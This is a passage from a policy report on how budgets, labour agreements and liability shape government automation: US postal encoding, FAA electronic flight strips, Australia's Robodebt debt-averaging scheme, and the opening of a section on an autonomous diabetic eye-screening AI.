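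Attrition became too slow a way to cut staff once the software improved. John Rapp, a Postal Service vice president, said in 1999 that the service could no longer afford to rely on it, Mayer reported. The service closed 23 centres between September 1999 and February 2001. Career staff moved to other postal jobs, and non-career staff lost theirs. When the Wichita centre closed, the Postal Service reassigned 417 career employees and offered 380 non-career employees help finding work elsewhere, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center*. WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported a similar split at a centre that had opened in 1994, where managers justified the layoffs by saying that the workers had never counted as full-time employees.

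The guarantee therefore protected the workers it covered and gave the Postal Service a reason to hire others it did not cover. Under the 1995 plan, the new systems would remove about 5,900 work-years from clerks and mail processors and add about 4,700 for transitional typists. Much of the saving came from lower hourly labor costs.

Automation did not reduce the total number of postal workers at first. After a decision to downsize, employment fell 2.6% by April 1993, then rose 9.5% by November 1995, according to GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995). *U.S. Postal Service*, testimony to Congress in 1996, concluded that higher labour costs had offset much of what the machines saved.

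### What agreements and laws now require for AI

Some states have begun to write job protections against AI into law. New York's governor signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act in December 2024, and the legislature amended it early in 2025. The act requires the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems. It also forbids state agencies to use AI in ways that displace employees, including by cutting their hours, pay or benefits, and it preserves existing union contracts.

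The strictness of New York's law depends largely on how courts and agencies read the word "position". If it means the person in the job, an agency can wait for a clerk to retire and then give the work to software, as the Postal Service did. If it means the job itself, the agency could not do so even after the clerk retired. The law would then be much stricter than the postal guarantee, because the postal unions never secured a promise that a given task would stay with people.

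Pennsylvania has relied more on consultation. It tested ChatGPT with about 175 state employees from early 2024. It also set up a group in which managers and union representatives, including those of Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union, discuss how the state uses generative AI. Such a group lets employees give their views before managers choose a tool, but it does not guarantee anyone's job.

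In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14251, which ended collective bargaining at federal agencies that it classed as doing national security work, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and most of the Department of Defense. These agencies employed roughly two-thirds of federal civilian staff. A second order in August added more agencies, including NASA. Unions sued, but appeals courts allowed the first order to take effect while the cases continued, and Veterans Affairs cancelled most of its union contracts that summer. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the bargaining rights.

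Federal unions had never been able to block a new technology, because the law leaves that choice to the agency. But a union with bargaining rights can insist on negotiating how managers introduce the technology and what they do for employees it harms. The orders removed those rights and the contracts based on them. Postal workers kept theirs because they bargain under the 1970 law.

### Do guarantees slow adoption or win cooperation?

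Job guarantees can slow automation because the savings arrive only as fast as staff leave. The Postal Service's figures confirm that this reduces the return on the machines. They also show that the effect can be small when a machine saves a great deal, and that an employer with unprotected workers can largely avoid it.

The usual reply is that workers with secure jobs will help make new systems work. The Postal Service tested a version of this idea when it agreed to pay more for typing in the hope of better relations with the APWU. GAO found that the Postal Service was disappointed. The union had asked for a pay rise of more than 32% for transitional staff and accounted for over three-quarters of pending grievances. The union's president disagreed, saying the centres were letting the two sides build a new relationship "from the ground up". Neither account is neutral, since the two sides were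 in a pay dispute at the time.

The postal case is a poor test of whether job guarantees make staff more cooperative, because the address-reading software did not need their cooperation. It either read an address or passed it on, and clerks could not choose to ignore it. Caseworkers, by contrast, can choose whether to use an AI assistant, and managers depend on them to report its mistakes. A caseworker who expects to lose her job if the tool works well has little reason to do either, so a guarantee ought to matter more for this kind of AI than it did for mail sorting.

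Direct evidence on that point is scarce. Employees in Pennsylvania's trial reported saving an average of 95 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT. That is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported, and the trial had no comparison group of workers without a union or without consultation. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Their data cover mainly private firms, and having a representative is different from having a job guarantee, but the result is evidence against the view that giving workers a voice generally keeps technology out.

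Comparing federal agencies that lost bargaining under the orders with those that kept it would not cleanly isolate the effect of union contracts on AI adoption, because hundreds of thousands of employees left the government in the same year. An agency that has lost a fifth of its staff may turn to AI because too few people are left to do the work, whatever its union contract used to say.

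## Air traffic control and expiring budgets: the United States and Canada

In 1970 Congress allowed the Postal Service to fund itself from postage and borrow to buy machines, but it has never given air traffic control the same freedom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most American controllers, depends on yearly appropriations for its equipment. In 1996 Canada moved its controllers out of the government and into Nav Canada, a non-profit company that charges airlines for its services and borrows to invest.

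Taxes on tickets and fuel provide most of the FAA's income, but the agency cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it. Nav Canada sets its own charges. Airlines, unions and the Canadian government nominate most of its directors, so the customers who pay for a new system have some say in choosing it. By 2017 Nav Canada's charges were 30% lower in real terms than in 1999, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Electronic Flight Strips* (2017), an article that favours similar reform in the United States. Nav Canada relies on its customers for income, so when air travel collapsed in 2020, it raised its charges by nearly 30% and cut staff.

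### From paper strips to electronic ones

A flight strip is a slip of paper listing one flight's details, such as the aircraft's call sign, type and route. Controllers in a tower line up the strips to keep track of the aircraft and mark the strips as they give instructions. A controller hands over responsibility for a plane by passing its strip to a colleague. An electronic strip shows the same details on a touchscreen and updates them for everyone at once. It saves time, but every aircraft still needs a controller, so the change threatened few jobs.

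Nav Canada's engineers wrote their own strip software, and NAV CANADA dates its first installation, in Toronto, to 1998. Eno lists tests in Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa in the same year. The third version of the software went into regular use between 2001 and 2003. By 2006 it had reached all of Canada's commercial airports and the terminal centres that guide aircraft around them, and by 2009 every Nav Canada facility used it. A company press release on Airport Technology gives the total as more than 70 sites. Nav Canada also sold the system abroad, and ten of Britain's busiest towers were using it when its British customer published NATS's *Pencils down, please!*

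The FAA announced a plan for electronic strips in 1983, 15 years before Nav Canada's first installation. It hoped to have them in 150 to 260 facilities by the end of the century.

| Date | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Paper strips | FAA announces electronic strips |
| 1998 | First electronic strips | Paper strips, after the FAA drops its first plan |
| 2006 | All commercial airports and terminal centres | Centres that control flights over the oceans |
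| 2009 | All facilities, more than 70 sites | No general use in towers |
| 2016 | – | Prototype in Phoenix, contract for 89 towers |
| Late 2022 | – | First tower with the final system |
| August 2026 | – | 21 towers |

### The Advanced Automation System

The 1983 plan included electronic strips in the Advanced Automation System, a project to replace the computers and workstations in towers, terminal centres and the en-route centres that handle aircraft between airports. The FAA also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23. It paid IBM and Hughes Aircraft for competing designs, then hired IBM in July 1988 under a contract worth up to $3.5bn.

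The contract mixed fixed-price and cost-plus terms. Before the award, GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1986) warned that both carried risks. A supplier would charge more for untested hardware if it had to fix the price, and the software, a major part of the work, would be on cost-plus terms. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) later found that more than 80% of the $1.5bn spent on the contract went through cost-reimbursable arrangements. The government therefore paid for most of the extra work when the schedule slipped.

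The schedule slipped partly because the FAA required key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM tried to achieve this with a very complicated design. By 1994 programmers had rewritten each line of the main en-route software once, on average. The FAA later accepted up to five minutes of failure a year.

The FAA also kept changing the contract. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) counted 63 changes by March 1991, which had added about $242m to the estimated cost. By June 1994 there had been more than 300. FAA officials told the inspector general that they had made changes with little regard for cost or schedule. They struggled to decide on the colour of the monitors and the format of the electronic strips.

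Controllers had a large part in the design, but the FAA managed their involvement badly. Programme managers saw their job as building the best possible system for more than 20 years ahead, so they consulted hundreds of controllers and technicians. The contractor treated their opinions as changes to the contract, and the cost and delays grew. Consulting controllers was sensible, because they would have to trust the system with aircraft in the air. But their requests went into a largely cost-plus contract, and for years nobody had clear authority to refuse them. According to *Advanced Automation System*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Li, 1994), the FAA did not name three senior officials to make final decisions on requirements until 1993.

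By late 1993 the FAA's estimate of the total cost had risen from $4.3bn to $5.9bn. An internal task force then estimated that $6.9bn was most likely and expected the main en-route component to arrive more than four years late. In June 1994 the FAA cancelled two of the five components and cut back the en-route one. It later dropped the tower component as too expensive. The features it gave up included electronic strips.

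The inspector general estimated that about $1bn of the $1.5bn contract was wasted, along with roughly $500m of the $1.1bn that the FAA spent on the rest of the programme. That put the total loss at about $1.5bn out of $2.6bn. These figures are rough because the FAA had never studied what it salvaged. The auditors relied on officials' judgement, including an assumption that 40% to 44% of some related work remained useful.

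Taxpayers bore the loss, partly because the FAA's lawyers doubted they could make the contractor pay. To cancel for default, the agency would have had to show that the company had not met its obligations. Many FAA employees believed the agency's own changes were partly to blame, and their testimony would have helped the company. So the FAA ended the work "for convenience", and the two sides gave up most of their claims against each other.

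Supporters of a separate air traffic corporation blamed the failure on government budgets and purchasing rules. Li rejected both explanations. Congress had provided about $2.6bn of the just over $2.9bn the administration requested, and withheld some of the difference because the work was in trouble. The inspector general also found no shortage of money. The failure is strong evidence against combining cost-plus contracts with unstable requirements, but weak evidence that annual budgets hold technology back.

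### New towers built without room for paper

In October 1995 Congress freed the FAA from many federal purchasing rules. The agency still used paper strips in its towers two decades later, so those rules were probably not the main cause of the delay.

The FAA developed its own prototype and ran it in the Phoenix tower for several years. It was so confident in the technology that it designed new towers in San Francisco and Las Vegas without the printers, tables and racks that paper strips need. But the prototype kept crashing, including on 16 May 2016, and the union said the FAA would have to remodel both towers before they could open (Lowy 2016, *Union*, Associated Press). The San Francisco tower had cost the FAA $77m and had no spare space.

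The controllers' union did not oppose electronic strips. Its president, Paul Rinaldi, complained that the FAA was "recreating the wheel" when it could buy a working system from Canada or several manufacturers. The union even backed a bill to move air traffic control into a non-profit corporation, because it wanted to end the cycle of failed technology projects and chronic understaffing. The bill did not become law.

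In 2016 the FAA signed a 12-year, $344m contract with Lockheed Martin for the Terminal Flight Data Manager at 89 towers. The system combines electronic flight strips with tools for managing aircraft on the ground. Leidos soon took over Lockheed's business in this field. The first installation slipped from January 2020 to October 2022, and the programme's expected cost rose from $795m to $950m, according to AINonline's *DOT Watchdog Warns of Delays, Uncertainties with Key FAA NextGen Program* (2024). The pandemic and funding problems contributed to the delays, according to FedScoop's *A look at the digital flight strip system used by the FAA* (2026).

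The FAA responded to the higher cost by cutting the number of towers from 89 to 49, as the DOT Office of Inspector General reported in 2024. The average cost per tower therefore rose from $8.9m to $19.4m. The cut was defensible because the remaining airports were large ones that accounted for more than 90% of the expected monetary benefits. However, 40 towers would keep using paper for longer because the programme had outgrown its budget. A body that could borrow against future charges could have equipped all 89 and paid over time.

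### The replacement programme that began in 2025

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. That summer Congress provided $12.5bn to replace much of the air traffic control system, which the FAA can spend until September 2029. The FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* says another $20bn is needed and calls the first sum a "down payment". The work is due to be finished by the end of 2028. In April 2026 officials were still lobbying Congress for the rest of the money, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *The BNATCS State of Play* (Fischer, Inman and colleagues, 2026).

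In December 2025 the FAA chose Peraton, the company that lost the Navy fee dispute, to coordinate the work. Peraton beat a joint bid by Parsons and IBM, MeriTalk reports. The contract has a ceiling of $1.5bn and is cost-plus-award-fee, according to a record on HigherGov, which means the government decides how much of the fee the contractor has earned. According to the FAA's *BNATCS fact sheet*, a committee of senior officials judges Peraton on schedule and quality, including cost control and measurable improvements in how the airspace system performs.

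Like other cost-plus terms, an award fee suits work that the FAA cannot fully describe in advance, and it gives Peraton more reason to perform well than a fixed fee would. But Peraton keeps no set share of any savings, so it gains from cutting costs only if the committee notices and rewards the savings.

The committee's verdict may not be favourable. Politico reported in August that FAA officials were unhappy with Peraton and might reduce its role (Pawlyk, 2026, *Trump’s FAA picked an unlikely contractor to lead its air traffic overhaul*). The report relies on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, so it is better evidence of tension than of who was at fault.

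The physical work has moved faster than in earlier programmes. *Modern Skies Summit* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), a booklet from April, lists the replacement of almost half of all copper wires, the conversion of about 270 radio sites and new surface-tracking systems at 54 airports. In January the government chose two companies to replace 612 radars, many from the 1980s (Funk, 2026, *Air traffic still runs on floppy discs in places*). By November the FAA had begun to replace information displays that still relied on floppy disks, and 435 facilities are due to receive new ones by the end of 2028 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Begins Replacing Floppy Disks in ATC Upgrade*).

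The booklet's figure for electronic strips is less impressive than it looks, because it includes 17 towers among the achievements of "just one year", while FedScoop's count of 18 by mid-July starts in November 2022. The FAA (2026) announced in late August that Louisville had become the 21st. The plan is again to equip 89 towers. To finish by the end of 2028, the FAA must convert 68 more in 28 months, or about 2.4 a month. It converted about one a month between late April and late August. Leidos expected to speed up, with a dozen more towers between mid-July and the end of the year.

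The FAA is also buying AI, mainly to help plan traffic. In June 2026 it signed a contract with Air Space Intelligence for software to run its national command centre (Graham, 2026, *FAA awards software and AI contract as part of air traffic control*). The FAA says another tool, SMART, combines 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. The agency has also shortlisted five companies to build a common platform for controllers. Leidos, one of the five, has a prototype that uses AI to help controllers spot possible conflicts between aircraft, while people still make the decisions. As of July the FAA had not secured full funding for the platform.

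The FAA's record on modernisation is a reason for caution. NextGen, a $15bn programme it launched in 2003, had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024 (Shepardson, 2025, *FAA ‘NextGen’ US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget*, Reuters).

### How much of the gap comes from the budget?

Canada's much lighter traffic is a poor explanation on its own for why American towers still use paper strips. Nav Canada handles 3.3 million flights a year by its own count, published in Aviation Week's *Air Navigation Data*, while FedScoop's figure of more than 45,000 a day for the United States comes to about 16 million a year. A new system does need more testing at a huge, crowded airport than at a quiet regional one. But the Canadian system works in busy British towers, and the FAA's 89 towers are not many more than Canada's 70-odd sites.

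Once installation began, the two countries moved at similar speeds. Canada equipped a little over six sites a year from 1998 to 2009, and the United States has equipped between five and six a year since late 2022. The comparison is loose because the American system does more and most of the towers equipped so far are at large airports, but it suggests that the FAA lost most of its time before the first installation, while specifying, building and abandoning systems.

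Nav Canada's ownership may have helped at that stage. IT Business reports that the company writes much of its software itself instead of inviting bids. When a Canadian controller asked for a change to a strip, an engineer in the same organisation could make it, whereas a similar request for the Advanced Automation System meant changing a contract. Writing software in-house doesn't guarantee success, though, since the FAA's own engineers built the Phoenix prototype. Canada also had trouble with large projects. When Nav Canada took over in 1996, it inherited a government contract with Hughes for a new automated system that was years late.

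Safety oversight also differs, because the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, while Nav Canada answers to a separate regulator, Transport Canada. It is hard to say which arrangement is faster. An outside regulator adds a set of approvals, but an agency that approves its own system bears the blame for a mistake alone. In either country, installing a system requires training and certifying every controller and testing the equipment before anyone relies on it.

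Some of the best evidence on how funding affects adoption comes from within the United States. The FAA planned to equip 89 towers with electronic strips, cut that to 49 when the cost rose, and returned to 89 after Congress provided the $12.5bn. Carey, in *Big Beautiful Bill Act Advances ATC Electronic Flight Strips*, credits the new law with giving the programme momentum. The supplier, the union and the technology stayed the same, but a new FAA administrator was pressing for speed at the same time. The FAA had also introduced electronic strips in its ocean centres in the mid-2000s, while it was funded by annual appropriations. Uncertain funding probably reduced and delayed the rollout after 2016, but it explains little of the failure before 1994.

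The FAA also has four years to spend the extra money, instead of the one year in an annual budget. Even its ordinary equipment money usually remains available for about three years, so the FAA is at less risk than most agencies of losing unspent money at the end of the year.

### Spending before the money expires

Most US agencies must commit their money for running costs by 30 September, the last day of the financial year. Officials who don't know what emergencies the year will bring have good reason to hold some back. Any money left over loses its value to the agency when the year ends, and a large unspent balance may persuade Congress to provide less next year. In September, officials will therefore accept projects that would not have been worth funding in March.

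Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) examined US federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of the year. The last week therefore accounted for nearly 9% of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2% if spending were even.

A year-end rush may only mean that an agency finished its paperwork late, so Liebman and Mahoney compared the quality of 686 major IT projects, which the government had rated using officials' evaluations and records of cost and schedule. The odds of a lower rating were roughly two to six times as high for projects from the last week of the year as for projects that began earlier.

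Difficult projects might also take longer to negotiate and so be agreed closer to September, which would make late projects look worse even if nobody had rushed them. The Department of Justice offers a partial check. Since 1992 it has been allowed to move unspent money into a fund for later investment, mainly in IT, so its officials had less to lose by waiting than those in other departments with the same fiscal year. Justice had only a small rise in IT spending at the end of the year, and no sign of the same fall in quality. The evidence on quality is less convincing than the evidence on spending, because the department had very few major projects late in the year. As a single department, Justice may also differ from others in ways unrelated to its budget.

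Expiring budgets could therefore lead agencies to buy more AI without using it more. An official with $500,000 left in mid-September can buy a year of software licences in a few days, but cannot clean up the agency's data or retrain its staff in that time. Letting agencies keep part of their unspent money would remove the reason to hurry, but legislators would lose some control because they could no longer reclaim every dollar an agency did not need.

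### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress tried a different remedy in December 2017, when it created the Technology Modernization Fund. Agencies apply to a board of federal technology officials for money to replace old systems. The board releases the money as a project meets its milestones. Agencies normally repay it within five years, plus a fee for the fund's running costs, so that the money can finance other projects.

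The fund addresses the problem of the claims agency in the first section, which needed $8m to save $5m a year and had no capital left. Suppose the agency borrows the $8m and repays $1.6m a year for five years. It keeps $3.4m of each year's saving, before the fee. The loan solves the shortage of capital, but if Congress responds to the saving by cutting the agency's budget by $5m, the agency still owes $1.6m a year and is worse off than if it had done nothing.

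The same law let agencies set up their own funds to hold IT savings for up to three years, an arrangement closer to the Justice Department's. Few did so, partly because many lacked the legal authority to transfer money into such a fund.

The lending fund's record is mixed. Congress gave it $100m for its first year and much less in each of the next few, while the government spends tens of billions of dollars a year on IT. When GAO reviewed the first projects in 2019, it found that their savings estimates were largely unreliable and that fees covered only a small part of the fund's costs. In 2021 Congress added $1bn in pandemic relief. The administration then relaxed the repayment terms, because urgent security work often makes a system safer without saving money, and allowed some agencies to repay only part of their awards.

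The easier terms helped the fund finance dozens of projects, but they meant that much of the money would not be repaid. Some members of Congress objected that the fund was turning from a lender into a source of grants. Later budgets provided little or no new money, and Congress let the fund's power to make new awards lapse in December 2025, when the fund still had unspent money.

Requiring full repayment would have kept the fund solvent, but it favours projects that quickly reduce an agency's own spending. A system that saves time for the public, or prevents a breach, may produce no money to repay a loan. Loans also suit the one-time replacement of a computer system better than AI services priced by use, whose bills continue after the loan ends. Nav Canada can recover both one-time and running costs through its charges, whereas an agency without paying customers still needs Congress to fund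 the running costs every year.

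## Australia's Robodebt: a savings target that rushed automation

A budget made an Australian benefits agency automate too soon, whereas uncertain yearly funding delayed electronic strips in American control towers. The Australian government counted on savings from an automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, before officials had tested the method. Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and the government later admitted that the scheme had no proper legal basis. All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.

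Robodebt's software compared records and did simple arithmetic, without using AI. But the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that automated decisions range from fixed formulas to machine learning, and that both raise similar problems of error and accountability.

### How the software produced a debt

Australia pays income support, such as unemployment benefit, every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The department had compared the two records for years. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 cases with the largest discrepancies, checked the files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details.

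According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, the new scheme's software divided a person's pay evenly over the fortnights that the employer said it covered, often the whole year. The department then asked the person to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If the person confirmed it or did not reply, the software used the average to recalculate the benefit for each fortnight. The department demanded repayment of any difference and routinely added a 10% penalty.

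Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims a benefit for the other half, when she has no work. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She reports all her income correctly.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights of picking | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Income she earned and reported | $2,000 | $0 |
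| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | $50 | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $450 |

The department would bill her for $5,850 plus a penalty of $585, although she owes nothing. Averaging has moved half her pay from months when she earned too much to claim into months when she did claim. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits do casual or seasonal work.

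The employer's yearly figure was correct, and the website did not warn her that the department would then average it, so she could easily have confirmed the figure and been billed. To disprove the debt, she needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who supplied no information. The Commission accepted that averaging can be legitimate when other evidence shows that a person had a regular income. But the department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

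### Savings first, testing later

The idea came from staff in the department's compliance branch, who were under pressure to review more cases. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation, and he approved further work on it, including the legal changes.

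No such legislation followed. Officials at Human Services removed the references to averaging, and the proposal went to a Cabinet committee 33 days after Morrison's approval with a statement that how the department assessed income would not change. The May 2015 budget included $1.7bn in expected savings over five years from the package that contained Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that most of this was to come from 866,857 reviews of past payments, which were expected to save a gross $1.1bn, or about $1,270 each.

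Staff working at the old rate would have needed 43 years to do that many reviews, so the savings depended on removing their checks. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. The forecast also treated a discrepancy between two records as a probable debt. Staff had already reviewed the largest discrepancies from those years and probably recovered most of the money.

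The first pilot took place in May and June 2015, after Cabinet had approved the savings. It covered 2,600 people, and about 60% of them did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, this rate would have led to probably inaccurate debts in 60% of reviews. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the department's head, but a senior manager decided not to send it.

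The department started the scheme on 1 July 2015 with staff doing the work manually, and moved it online the next year. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, without having tested the web pages on users. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, or 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

By then the government had extended the scheme to five more years of records and was counting on the extra savings to help balance the budget. A minister who stopped it would have had to find the money elsewhere or admit to a larger deficit. When newspapers ran many stories about false debts in December 2016 and January 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before averaging but kept the averaging.

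Politics also contributed. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government might have pursued these debts even without budget pressure. But the budget explains why the scheme was rushed better than politics alone, and it gave officials a savings target to defend. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the public service, found that almost all the officials it investigated failed to challenge the scheme as concerns grew.

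The savings fell far short of the forecast. The department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme cost about $941m and saved about $406m, a loss of $535m before any compensation.

### Why the risk of being sued did not stop it

| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts that the government based on averaging | 433,000 | $1.763bn |
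| Money it collected and promised to refund | 381,000 | $751m |
| First settlement, which the court approved in 2021 | 394,000 | $112m, including legal costs |
| Second settlement, from September 2025 | about 125,000 | $475m, plus up to $73.5m in costs |

The first three rows come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the last row's total as $548.5m. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Australia agrees record 309 million payout for robodebt victims* puts repayments and compensation at $2.4bn, but the sums reach that figure only if they include about $1bn of uncollected debts that the government cancelled.

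Anyone who received a bill could challenge it before a tribunal, and several tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people could not learn from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme in 2017, but officials misled his office, and he reported that the software followed the law.

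Suing alone made little financial sense because a lawsuit would cost much more than the average of about $1,970 that the government collected from each person who paid. The first two challenges reached the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated one woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government conceded the second case that November, more than four years after the scheme began.

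The class action that followed depended on a law firm, Gordon Legal, which charged no fee unless it won and promised to pay the government's costs if the court ordered the applicants to pay them. The judge doubted that a commercial funder would have backed the case.

The law also limited what the government stood to lose. The judge considered the negligence claims weak and doubted that the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care like the one doctors owe their patients. The strong claim was for unjust enrichment, which makes a defendant give back money it had no right to take. Suppose a department wrongly collects $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and 50 of them contest it and win. The department refunds $100,000 and keeps $1.9m. Even if everyone sued and won, it would owe little more than the money it took, interest and legal costs.

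When the class action settled, the government had already refunded most of the money or promised to, so the $112m was mostly in place of interest. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that 54% of recipients received less than $300 and a quarter received less than $50. Many people had told the court about anxiety and hardship, and some bereaved families linked a suicide to the scheme.

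The second settlement was much larger because new evidence emerged after the first. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A new government then set up the Royal Commission, which obtained the internal legal advice and emails. Gordon Legal appealed in September 2024, and a year later Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the government would pay $475m, subject to the court's approval. People had until May 2026 to register, and in September the government was still preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

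Taxpayers bear the cost of the refunds and the settlements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

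### What Australia changed

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concerned the budget. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question, and that departments show the finance ministry the basis for any savings they expect from checking benefit claims. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has made these changes to the budget process. If they had applied in 2015, the lawyers' warning would have gone to Cabinet with the proposal. But none of the recommendations requires a department to test a method before the budget counts its savings.

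The Commission also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek a review, plain explanations, published algorithms and a body to audit the systems. Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) found 46 laws that allow automated decisions, only some of which include safeguards. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) shows that the department was still "considering" a framework in August 2025. The government made the framework one of its AI safety priorities in July 2026, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September, and her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) notes that the framework still did not exist.

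From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires agencies and many companies to disclose their use of automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). Disclosure helps people ask questions, but it may not be enough to stop a scheme like Robodebt. Newspapers were explaining its income averaging by January 2017, and it lasted almost three more years. Parliament also looks more closely at new laws, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will examine any provision that lets a computer make decisions requiring judgement.

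Since September 2024, the Digital Transformation Agency has required federal agencies to name an official accountable for their use of AI and to publish a statement about that use. These rules would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its formula was not AI.

### Did the episode make Australia slower or safer?

Robodebt seems to have made officials more cautious about automating debt recovery. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, describes its machine learning for fraud and debt as "a long, long way" from ready for use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. But Robodebt has not kept AI out of government offices, and about 7,600 federal staff tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the first half of 2024. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) also reports that automated decisions are spreading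 in aged care and disability services.

The budget changes probably make a repeat less likely, because they address how an unlawful proposal got through Cabinet. The courts are now a stronger deterrent, since a government can expect a large bill if its officials hide legal advice. But the second settlement followed a change of government and a public inquiry, which officials planning a new system would not normally expect.

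Public memory of Robodebt may now be the quickest check on programmes that resemble it. According to *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026), in November 2026 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed a pause in tax office letters about unpaid pension contributions after reports compared them to Robodebt. The tax office defended its work, saying it had collected $2.2bn in such liabilities. A comparison like this can stop an accurate programme as easily as a faulty one, and the auditor that the Royal Commission proposed would be better placed to tell them apart.

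## AI that diagnoses patients: who is liable and who pays

A patient who goes blind after a missed diagnosis may have a claim worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas few people could afford to sue over a Robodebt bill. Doctors, hospitals and software companies therefore worry about liability before they let a program diagnose anyone. They also need someone to pay for the diagnosis. In the United States, an eye test for people with diabetes was the first AI product to face both problems with no doctor checking its results.

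### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This disease, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes, and regular screening prevents 95% of the resulting loss of sight, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Doctors recommend yearly screening, but more than half of patients miss it, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

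In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis on its own. Its maker, IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the back of each eye, and the software returns a result in about ten minutes. If it finds more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient comes back in a year. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* says the software makes the diagnosis "without human oversight".

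The FDA relied on a trial of 900 adults at primary care clinics with no earlier diagnosis of the disease. Researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist centre that graded more detailed images of the same eyes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease, who made up nearly 24% of the total, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. At those rates, a clinic that tests 1,000 people would find 208 of the 238 with more than mild disease, miss 30, and send 71 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Many of the missed patients would be tested again a year later, and the disease usually advances slowly.

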